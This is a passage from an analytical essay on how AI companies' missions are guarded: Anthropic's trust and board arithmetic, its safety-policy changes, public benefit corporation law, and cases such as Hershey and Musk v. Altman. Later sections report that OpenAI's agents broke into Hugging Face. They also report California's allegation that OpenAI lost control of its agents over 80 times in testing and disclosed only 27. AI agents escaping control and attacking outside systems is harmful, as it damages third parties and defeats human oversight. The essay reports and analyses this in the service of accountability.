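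One of the trust's four seats is for a "designated" director. When the trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's summary of the October 2026 filing. Zinner notes that one trust seat carries an additional approval requirement, so the final prospectus kept at least that part of the rule. The limited voting rights of Class E stock would also fit an employee vote of this kind.

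Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". Her appointment was possible because the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company.

Suppose most of the founders' values drift and they want to release a model the trustees consider too dangerous. The three directors the founders elected vote for the release, so the trust can block it only if all four of its own directors vote against it. The trust can freely replace three of those four if they waver. But if the fourth, the designated director, sides with the founders, the committee can refer that person's removal to the employees. If the employees keep the director, the founders win by four votes to three.

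An empty seat could also help the founders. If the designated seat fell vacant and the employees rejected the trust's candidate, the board would have three directors on each side. Under the charter that applied before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, the founders would win again.

The trust can therefore count on three seats, but it has a majority only if the designated director or the employees cooperate. This may be what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. 凤凰网's summary suggests that Anthropic has turned the staff revolt that saved Sam Altman's job into a formal procedure. A vote on one seat would do less damage than 700 people threatening to leave. But the voters would work for the executives whom the trust was trying to restrain, and many would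 own shares whose price depended on the result. They could still be more cautious than the founders, since many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety.

The trustees might instead drift while the founders stay faithful to the mission. They might come to see their job as helping a successful company succeed. They could fill three seats with people who agreed, but the founders would still choose three directors who didn't. The committee could refer the remaining seat to the staff, whose choice would decide which side had a majority. This rule might therefore protect the mission, even though it could defeat the trust in the previous case.

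If the founders and the trustees drift in the same direction, together they elect all seven directors. Employees might reject one candidate, but public shareholders could not outvote the Class F share even if they were unanimous. Those shareholders would have a chance only if the founders split so evenly that the Class F votes followed the public shareholders' votes. Drift on both sides is plausible because the trustees consult the company's leaders about new trustees and get much of their information from its staff.

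Counting seats also assumes that nobody changes the rules during a dispute. The Redstone family changed them at CBS, and Anthropic's founders have a majority too. The trust's four seats give it much less power unless its rights also stop the founders from raising the number of directors needed for a decision.

### What it would take to remove the trust

The founders might prefer to abolish the trust instead of fighting it over each board seat. According to loops, the charter before the listing gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that time. TechCrunch has since reported, according to 凤凰网's summary, that the trust will last until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trust itself decides to withdraw and the board approves.

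The summary leaves open whether the founders' Class F votes count towards the 85%. It also mentions the rule while discussing the period after founder control ends, when there would be no Class F votes to count. Suppose, though, that the rule already applies and that they do count. If a fraction s of the Class A votes supports removal, the founders reach the threshold when

50.1 + 49.9s ≥ 85, or s ≥ 0.70

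So the founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes, some of which are their own. A rough estimate from the reported stakes is that they hold about a seventh of the Class A stock. If they kept it, they would need the support of about 65% of the Class A shares held by others, or more than 80% if only Class A votes counted.

Either figure would be hard to reach. It would be even harder if the rule counted all existing votes instead of only those cast, because every shareholder who didn't vote would then help the trust. But the founders would find it easiest to win over other shareholders just after the trustees had blocked something profitable, because both groups would then want the same thing.

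Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, and that the key difference was investors' power to terminate the trust. If Class F votes count, outside investors can no longer terminate it without the founders. Even if those votes don't count, the founders' Class A shares come close to the 15% needed to block termination.

The trustees can also give up their control on their own initiative. The board would have to approve, but the trust elects most of the board. Like the Reuters trustees, they might give up control if they thought the company's future depended on it.

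### Late appointments and a changing membership

The trust has been slow to fill board seats, the one power it undoubtedly has. Press accounts from 2024 gave the dates when it would become entitled to its second and third seats, and the February 2026 charter added a fourth.

| Seat | Trust could fill it from | Trust filled it in | First director |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive |
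| Second | July 2024 | May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| Third | November 2024 | February 2026 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors |
| Fourth | February 2026 | April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis |

Anthropic kept its promise that the trust's appointees would make up a majority of the board within four years. But that majority lasted only a few weeks, because Kreps, one of the appointees, resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty in late October, so the trust had appointed three of the six serving directors.

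The vacancy came at a bad time because Delaware law generally requires a board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, so Anthropic's directors had to consider the founders' new share while one of the trust's seats was empty. The chief executive's tie-breaking vote should not have mattered, because he presumably had a conflict of interest. Perhaps the trust's directors thought founder control was the best defence against outside investors, and would have approved the share with a full board. Even so, this was the largest shift of power towards the founders since Anthropic created the trust, and there is no public sign that the trustees objected or asked for anything in return.

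The trust's membership has also changed quickly, and only Neil Buddy Shah, its chair, remains from the first five trustees. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other four were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both ran charities; and Paul Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Bahl and Robinson stepped down in January 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was joining.

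Cuéllar served for about seven months. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His move shows a gap in the rule against financial interests, even if he behaved impeccably as a trustee. A trustee with no shares can still hope for a senior job at the company, and opposing its leaders would hurt their chances of getting one. A ban on working for Anthropic for several years after leaving the trust would close the gap.

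Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. He, Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, were the four trustees at the time of the listing, with one place vacant. Going by the announced arrivals and departures, the trust has not had all five members since 2023. The trustees choose new members themselves, so they are responsible for the vacancies, although good candidates who have no ties to the AI industry and are willing to forgo its money may be hard to find.

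### Changes to Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's best-known safety promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards a model would need. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not put those safeguards in place. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees have also received the company's reports on models' capabilities and safeguards before release.

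This role is real but consultative, and Anthropic has loosened the policy more than once. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who had access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The change may have been sensible, since such employees are very hard to guard against. But the timing was unfortunate, because a safety policy is supposed to set requirements before a company has a product ready to release.

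A much larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be no safer. This is the same reasoning as in Hart and Zingales's two-firm case.

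The argument may well be correct, but a company would also make it if competition had weakened its founders' commitment. The founders knew they would have rivals when they wrote the original promise. A company needs a guardian to judge which explanation is right. By then, the trust's appointees made up half of the serving directors, and the policy required the board to consult the trustees. The trustees' advice is not public, but whether they supported or opposed the change, they did not stop it.

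The trustees may have had more influence over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic accepted a commercial cost by offering it only to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. The trustees reportedly advised the company on limiting the release, which is the closest the public record comes to showing their involvement in a decision about a particular model. But Anthropic's leaders are not known to have wanted a wider release, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if they had.

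The trust is not publicly known to have used its powers against the founders' wishes, so by the standard applied to the other mechanisms, it is untested. The founders appear unable to cancel the trust's rights alone, a protection the guardians at Meta and SpaceX lacked, but it is not yet known whether those rights would hold up in a dispute.

### Criticism and defence

Critics have complained for years that they couldn't judge the trust because Anthropic hadn't published its terms. In 2024 some argued that the trust might be powerless, since nobody outside the company knew how large a majority of stockholders could override it. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and said that it could block important decisions.

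That description probably overstates its power. According to Popular AI, the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise and choose directors who will say no, but unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they have no known right to halt the release of a model. The confusion is a good reason to publish the documents. In early October, loops asked Anthropic to release the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might limit the trustees' choice of directors.

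The founders' part in choosing the first trustees is a weaker objection than it used to be, since somebody had to choose them and four of the five have left. It still matters that the company's board picked the first group and that each group then chose its successors, each time after hearing the chief executive's views. A founder could keep people who would make trouble off such a body without forcing anybody onto it.

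Mowshowitz instead worries that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Unlike Christiano, none of the current trustees has made a career in AI safety research, and all four directors the trust has appointed came from running businesses. They know how to question a chief executive about money, but it is less clear that they would notice if a test of a dangerous model had gone wrong, or would trust their own judgment over that of the founders, several of whom are leading AI researchers. But Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Narasimhan, as the head of a drug company, has more experience than most people of holding back a product until the evidence is good enough.

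In its defence, Anthropic says it expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions to the company and step in only for extreme events, such as a choice between checking a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market. Some defenders add that they have confidence in the present leaders and value the trust as a backstop in case the balance later shifts towards shareholders. On this view, one would expect the trustees to have intervened little while the founders hold to their original values. But the trustees must still be able to recognise an emergency, and they will be better prepared if all their seats are filled.

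## Legal duties to a mission, and who can enforce them

Anthropic, like OpenAI's commercial arm, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors have a legal duty to consider its mission even if its trustees never use their votes. How well this duty protects the mission depends on how much discretion it leaves the directors and who can sue them.

### What Delaware requires of directors

Delaware's statute requires a PBC's directors to balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects and the public benefit, but it doesn't say how much weight to give each. In Hart and Zingales's example, the dirty option earns $50 more than the clean one and does $60 of damage. A director who counts each dollar of damage as 10 cents of lost profit would choose the dirty option, one who counts it as 90 cents would choose the clean one, and both could say they had balanced profit against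 the damage.

A court would probably accept either answer. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors satisfy the duty if they were properly informed, had no conflict of interest and did not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict unless it would at an ordinary company. An Anthropic founder with $21 billion of shares can therefore vote on whether to delay a profitable model and still have the statute's protection.

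Directors also risk little of their own money. Delaware lets a company's charter spare them from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance the three interests counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. A plaintiff who won would be more likely to get a court order than compensation.

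A PBC must send its stockholders a statement of its progress towards the public benefit at least every two years. The board chooses the standards for measuring that progress, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement. OpenAI had to promise the attorneys general of California and Delaware more. According to Not For Private Gain, it must publish a report on its mission every year, and the first is due in the autumn of 2026.

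### Who can sue a PBC's directors

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, owning $2 million worth of shares together is also enough, which is a lower threshold than 2% if the company is worth more than $100 million.

Very few investors own the 2% of OpenAI needed to enforce its duty to the public. Not For Private Gain values the OpenAI Foundation's stake, about a quarter of the company, at close to $200 billion, so 2% would be worth around $15 billion. Anthropic had a similar barrier until it listed its shares. At the closing price on 20 November 2026, an investor would need only about 23,000 shares. The listing exposed Anthropic to more pressure for profit, but it also made the company's duty to the public much easier to enforce.

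An investor can't avoid the minimum by suing in her own name, because the section now covers every kind of action. The earlier version, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

Stockholders are also an odd choice to enforce a public purpose. Anyone who buys $2 million of Anthropic stock to defend its mission could be outnumbered by investors who want higher returns, and those investors can use the same section to complain that the directors gave profit too little weight. No Delaware court is publicly known to have found that a PBC's directors broke the balancing duty in either direction.

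The people a safety mission is meant to benefit can't sue under the statute, because its public benefit provisions create no duty to anyone who has an interest in the benefit. Otherwise, if a company promised to benefit humanity, everyone would be a beneficiary who could sue, and its directors would face a lawsuit over every product, some of them from rivals. A purpose trust can deal with this problem by naming an enforcer, but PBC law has no equivalent.

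People whom a company injures can still sue it under ordinary law, whether or not it has a mission. Hugging Face, for example, could seek damages for the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But such a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is too late for the catastrophes that safety missions are mainly meant to prevent.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

The Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 and at first required holders of two thirds of the stock to approve giving up the status. A 2020 reform removed that rule. A company can now give up the status through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve, unless the company's charter sets a stricter requirement.

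Under the old rule, Anthropic's founders, with their 50.1% of the vote, would have needed about a third of everyone else's votes to end the company's PBC status. Under the current rule, they could give stockholder approval on their own if the Class F share votes on the amendment and the charter doesn't require more. The board would still have to propose the change first, so the directors the trust elects are a better protection than the stockholder vote.

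Elon Musk set up xAI, which developed the Grok models, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. The company later gave up that status without telling the public. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, xAI had done so by 9 May 2024. At that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

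There is no public evidence that PBC status ever stopped xAI from doing anything, so Musk may not have overridden a working constraint. The people in control could remove the status when they liked. Outsiders had no vote, and most didn't know about the change for more than a year. A company that wants its PBC status to bind later leaders could require a larger vote to end it, the consent of an independent guardian, and a public announcement well before the vote.

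### Craigslist: founders who said profit wasn't the point

Founders of an ordinary company can have the opposite problem, because a shareholder can sue them for caring about something other than profit. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran the classified-advertising website craigslist largely as a community service, and most listings were free. They owned about 72% of the shares, and the auction company eBay had bought the other 28% in 2004. In 2007, eBay launched a competing site in the United States.

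Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three defences in January 2008:

- They staggered the directors' terms, so that eBay no longer had enough votes to fill a seat by itself.
- They offered one new share for every five to any shareholder who gave craigslist first refusal on a sale of its stock. They accepted and eBay didn't, so eBay's stake fell to just under 25%.
- They adopted a poison pill that discouraged eBay from buying more shares or selling its whole stake to one buyer.

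In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled the new shares and the poison pill but let the staggered terms stand. The founders had argued that the pill would protect craigslist's culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay, so it was meant to guard against value drift in their successors. Chandler accepted that they sincerely believed in the culture but ruled that directors of a for-profit company couldn't use a poison pill to defend a policy that openly aimed at something other than increasing the company's value to stockholders.

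The ruling is narrower than it sounds. The founders lost because they had used corporate defences against a minority shareholder and said openly that profit wasn't their reason. Chandler didn't order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and the company carried on much as before until eBay sold its stake back to it in 2015. If the directors of Meta or Alphabet delayed a dangerous model, they could almost always argue that a disaster would be bad for business, and a court would be very unlikely to second-guess them.

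Shareholders can't easily force such a company to be more careful, either. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a Meta shareholder's claim that the company's directors should consider the damage it did to the rest of the economy, where its investors also own shares. The judge held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that particular company.

Newmark and Buckmaster would have had a better defense if craigslist had been a public benefit corporation, since they could have named its service to users as the public benefit. Delaware didn't offer that status until three years after they lost. Even with it, a court might have asked whether they were protecting the users or their own control.

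### Who can sue a charity

A nonprofit has no shareholders to hold its directors to account, so the state does this instead. If directors divert a charity's assets from its purpose, the attorney general can go to court to block a transaction, recover money or remove the people responsible. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* points out that in California this official has the primary responsibility for supervising charitable funds. The foundation belonged to a coalition that wanted Attorney General Rob Bonta to stop OpenAI from enriching investors with nonprofit assets, which the coalition estimated at over $300 billion.

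Donors usually can't sue, even if they founded the charity. The law treats a gift as finished once the donor has made it, so she then has no more claim on the money than anybody else. However, a gift agreement can reserve a right to enforce its terms, and many states let a person who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. A serving director of a nonprofit can often sue the other directors, but a founder who leaves the board generally gives up that right. California's attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name.

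Nobody can compel an attorney general to act. Musk made California's attorney general, Bonta, a party to his lawsuit against OpenAI, and Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Bonta was conducting his own investigation at the time, so his request doesn't show indifference. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, a spokesman for Delaware's attorney general said that state intervention in a corporation's basic structure "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Delaware needed an outside law firm and financial analysts to negotiate with OpenAI, and most charities are too small to justify that expense.

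### Hershey: a state stops a sale

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a school for orphans in Pennsylvania in 1909, and he later gave its trust control of his company. By 2002 the trust owned about 31% of the company's shares and held about 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, and the state attorney general's office had encouraged the trustees to spread their investments. In July the trustees confirmed that they were looking for a buyer for the whole company, and Hershey's share price rose by about a quarter in a day.

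In the town of Hershey, which the founder had built around his factory, residents and workers protested that a buyer would cut jobs. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor that November. In August he went to the Orphans' Court, the county court that supervises charitable trusts in Pennsylvania. He argued that the public interest he represented included the interest of the community around the school, and that the sale could badly hurt that community. On 4 September Judge Warren Morgan temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale.

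The trustees appealed, and bids continued to arrive, including one of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. On 17 September, the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject it and end the sale. An appeal court upheld the injunction the next day, after the trustees had already ended the sale. Ten of the 17 trustees left the board within a few months as part of a reform that Fisher supported. Fisher lost the election, and Pennsylvania passed a law making it harder for trusts like this one to sell control of a local employer.

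The trust still controls the company, so the state's intervention held, but it may not have served the charity. Two legal scholars, Klick and Sitkoff, estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which the trust's share was about $850 million. That share would have paid for the education of poor children, whose interests the attorney general was supposed to protect. The trust's purpose was to run a school, and it didn't require the trustees to keep the company, let alone to keep jobs in the town.

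In the state's defence, the company's shares rose well above Wrigley's offer within a few years, and the founder had planned the school, the town and the factory together. But the trustees could also have earned a return by investing Wrigley's money. Critics mainly complained that Fisher had protected local voters at the expense of the beneficiaries, and that complaint doesn't depend on how the shares later performed. If a laboratory's guardians wanted to close a dangerous but profitable project, a state official could likewise side with the people who worked on it.

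### Musk v. Altman

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and sued again in federal court in August. His federal complaint alleged fraud, racketeering and breach of contract, among other things, but only three claims remained at the end of the trial in the spring of 2026. They were that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

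Under the charitable-trust claim, Musk had to show that he gave the money for a particular charitable purpose and that OpenAI then used it for something else. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, reverse OpenAI's conversion, and award damages, which Capital Brief put at more than $180 billion and The Decoder (2026) at $134 billion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial, a stage most donors do not reach.

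Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that "you can't steal a charity". He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI replied that Musk had donated without conditions and that it had restructured because it needed to keep up with Google DeepMind. It also called the lawsuit a rival's attempt to slow it down. Musk, who owned a competitor, denied this.

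On 18 May a jury of nine took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue after learning of the conduct he complained of, and the jury found that he had known by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict at once. The charitable-trust and unjust-enrichment claims failed because they were filed too late, and the claim against Microsoft failed with them.

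The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, because under the verdict form it stopped at the time limit for suing. Both sides have described the result as if it settled more than that. Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only question was when, while OpenAI's supporters treated the verdict as vindication. The trial did make a good deal of evidence public, including Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee.

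Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may struggle there, because appeal judges are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, such as the jury's finding on when he learned of the conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for that finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The time limit is a particular problem for anyone suing over value drift. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, when its nonprofit board still had full control, and didn't publicly propose to end that control until December 2024. A donor who sued at the first step would have had little harm to show, while one who waited until the change was unmistakable risked being too late to challenge the earlier steps. A new breach can sometimes start a new limitation period. California gives its attorney general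 ten years to bring a case over charitable assets, which suits slow change much better.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company on 16 November 2026, two months after his office announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

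The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab" and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

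California based the case on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires the state to prove that OpenAI departed from its mission, so Bonta could bring much the same case against a company that had never promised to benefit humanity. Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman also relied on consumer law and concerned the risks of ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press.

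This makes the case easier to argue in some ways, because a court only has to decide whether OpenAI misled or endangered people, not what it means for AGI to benefit everyone. But if the main legal risk in a safety promise is that a state will call it misleading, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise less. In an action to enforce the mission or OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, a court could instead consider whether the directors had put safety ahead of profit when they decided to resume the tests.

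Suing the Foundation along with the company is also unusual, because the Foundation is meant to restrain the company. Naming it as a defendant makes sense if it failed to supervise the tests, but any penalty it paid would come out of a charity's funds.

The state wants a court order to end the alleged practices, restitution, any profits from the practices, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would come to only $400,000. They would be far higher if it counted each misled customer as a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter more than the money, since a judge could set conditions for future tests and punish the company for ignoring them.

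### What has made attorneys general effective

Attorneys general have changed the outcome in two of these disputes. Pennsylvania stopped the Hershey sale. In 2025 California and Delaware made OpenAI drop its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and their agreements with OpenAI have been in force for more than a year. In both cases the state could block a transaction that the other side wanted to complete quickly. A state has much less leverage over a company that drifts from its mission through hundreds of ordinary decisions that don't need state approval.

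An attorney general also answers to the voters of a single state. The California Attorney General's Office announced the OpenAI agreement in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which listed OpenAI's commitment to remain in California alongside the protections for safety and charitable assets. An elected official can reasonably want to keep a large employer in the state, but doing so doesn't help most of the people OpenAI's mission covers. That goal might also make a future attorney general less willing to impose a costly restriction on the company.

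Private plaintiffs have had less success in defending a mission. eBay won, but it was enforcing its rights as an investor against founders who put their users first. Musk had the money for years of litigation and still didn't get a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promise. A PBC stockholder with enough shares could bring a case sooner, but the only evidence might be a progress report written to the board's own standards.

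In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, even an attorney general with legal power to demand documents had not obtained a full list of the incidents four months after the attack. Anyone without that power would depend on OpenAI's disclosures or on an employee willing to talk.

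## How guardians are chosen, replaced and overruled

Attorneys general seldom step in, so a company's mission usually depends on guardians whom nobody oversees. Guardians' values can change for the same reasons as a founder's, and the change is harder to notice because a trustee who stops asking awkward questions doesn't announce it and probably gets along better with everyone.

### Who fills the seats

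Every way of choosing guardians keeps out some kinds of drift and lets in others.

| Who chooses | Guards against | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | Successors and investors who never shared the mission | The founder's own drift |
| Sitting guardians | Pressure from later leaders and owners | A slow shift in the whole group |
| Outside bodies, such as a university | Drift common to everyone around the company | Drift or loss of interest in the outside body |
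| Staff | Leaders who abandon the mission that employees joined for | Choices that make employees' shares more valuable |
| Lot | Any faction that tries to pack the board | Drift across the whole pool of candidates |

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022), a guide from an association of mostly conservative donors, advises founders to pick trustees they know personally, including some from a younger generation, and to work closely with them while they can. This is good advice for a founder who worries about what will happen after her death, but poor advice if her own values might drift, because trustees who learned the mission from her will tend to accept her later version of it.

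Outside appointment deals with that problem better. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, which appoints the Carlsberg Foundation's board, has no reason to care what the brewery's chief executive thinks of its choices. But an outside body may know little about the company, and may come to treat board seats as honours for its distinguished members.

Choosing guardians by lot is rare in business but has a long history in politics. For about five centuries, Venice chose its doge through alternating rounds of lot and election, which made it very hard for a family to know whom to bribe. A company could draw its trustees by lot from a list of qualified people nominated by several universities and charities. This would prevent the company's leaders from grooming a friend for the job, though it wouldn't find the best candidate.

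### Five trustees

Suppose a trust has five trustees, and each has a probability p of staying faithful to the mission over some period. If they drift independently, the probability that at least three stay faithful is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each of five trustees independently has a 0.8 probability of staying faithful, the probability that a majority does is 0.94. If the trustees choose one another and all drift together, that probability falls to 0.8, the same as for a single trustee.

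| Chance that each trustee stays faithful | Five, independent | Nine, independent | Any number, drifting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The bottom row shows that when each trustee is more likely than not to drift, independence makes a faithful majority less likely, and extra seats make it less likely still. Even if trustees are selected separately, they still need to be people who are unlikely to drift.

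Real boards fall somewhere between trustees who all drift together and trustees who drift independently. Suppose the trustees all stay faithful or all drift together half the time, and act independently the other half. If each stays faithful with probability p = 0.8, a board of five keeps a faithful majority with probability 0.87, and adding seats can never raise this above 0.90. Selecting trustees separately, from more varied backgrounds, matters more than adding seats. If that reduces the share of the time they move together to a quarter, a board of five reaches 0.91.

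The number of seats any one source controls also matters. If the same people choose three of the five trustees, and those three drift together, the probability falls back to 0.8 and the two trustees chosen separately make no difference. The OpenAI Foundation's two independent directors could be in that position whenever its full board of 11 votes. If no source fills more than two of the five seats, the probability is at least about 0.9.

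Vacancies also make a faithful majority less likely. With one seat empty, as at Anthropic's trust when the company listed its shares, three of the remaining four trustees must stay faithful to form a majority, and the probability of that drops from 0.94 to 0.82. Most of the drop comes from two-two ties, which tend to favour the company's leaders because guardians usually have to act to stop them.

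The model leaves out the possibility that a faithful trustee may not hear about a problem or may lack the nerve to act. If a faithful majority has only an even chance of learning about a dangerous decision in time, the 0.94 probability falls to 0.47, and better information would help more than better selection. Trustees from different backgrounds may also grow alike after years of attending the same meetings and hearing the same managers' briefings. On the other hand, trustees who drift separately may drift in different directions, so three who have all lost sight of the mission may still disagree about what to do instead. The model also treats every departure from the original aims as a loss, though some will be improvements.

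### Terms, removal, pay and information

A long term frees a guardian from worrying about reappointment, but gives her more time to drift. A single non-renewable term is a reasonable compromise, especially if the seats fall vacant at different times. With five seats and five-year terms, somebody who captured the appointments process would have to fill three vacancies to gain a majority, which would take up to three years. With ten-year terms it would take up to six. Anthropic's trust instead uses one-year terms that can be renewed.

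Somebody must be able to remove a guardian who is ill, corrupt or never turns up, but it is hard to stop them from using the same power against a guardian who disagrees with them. The trust document could list the permitted grounds for removal and have a court or an outside arbitrator decide whether they apply. But refusing to renew a guardian's term, the method Tata's trustees used, requires no grounds.

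Pay is a similar problem. If the company sets it, the leaders can reward compliant guardians, and if the guardians set it, they have a conflict of interest. The Ford Foundation's *Audit Committee Charter* (2022) has a committee of trustees recommend trustees' pay after considering what comparable organisations pay. All the committee's members must be independent under the board's independence standards, and they also oversee the conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies. These rules are sensible, but they still rely on trustees to oversee one another. A trust document could instead tie pay to an outside figure, such as a judge's salary.

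Guardians of an AI company also need a few staff who understand the technology and a lawyer who represents no one else at the company. They need a budget that the company can't reduce during a dispute, which probably means fixing a sum or a formula in advance. Since they can't request a report they don't know exists, the company should have to send them certain documents regularly, including reports of incidents and of decisions to resume work afterward.

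### The Ford Foundation

The best-known complaint about a self-renewing board came from Henry Ford II, a grandson of the carmaker. His father, Edsel, created the Ford Foundation in 1936. Henry became its president when Edsel died, appointed the committee that wrote its statement of purpose, the Gaither Report, and helped recruit trustees from outside the family. *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* (Fleishman, 2018) quotes a 1973 interview in which Ford called himself stupid for letting this happen: "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board." He still thought the report was good.

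Ford sent his resignation letter on 11 December 1976. He was then the last member of his family on a board of 14, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative critic of the foundation. The letter became public in January 1977, and many accounts date his departure to that year. In it, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and asked the trustees and staff to consider their obligations to the economic system that had funded it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*. He also thought the foundation was spreading a reduced income over too many programmes.

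The letter changed very little. Five months later Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that the staff had discussed it widely without reaching a consensus, and that many thought he should have stayed on the board if he felt so strongly. They had a point, because by resigning he gave up even the small influence of one vote in 14. His family had no seat for more than 40 years, until the Ford Foundation elected his relative Henry Ford III.

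Conservative writers have often used the case as proof that foundations betray their donors. Fleishman replies that a foundation can't depart from an intention nobody set down, and that Ford himself had a leading part in choosing its mission and its senior officers. Fleishman isn't neutral either, since he was defending permanent foundations against people who want donors to avoid them, but he seems to be right on this point. His defence is little comfort to anyone designing a guardian, though, because a self-renewing board can move far from what its founders wanted without breaking a rule if its purpose is broad enough, and "benefit humanity" is at least as broad as anything in the Gaither Report.

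John M. Olin, an industrialist, took Ford's resignation as a warning and told the trustees of his own foundation to spend all its money within their working lifetimes, so that only people he had known would ever control it. A company meant to keep operating can't do this.

### The Barnes Foundation

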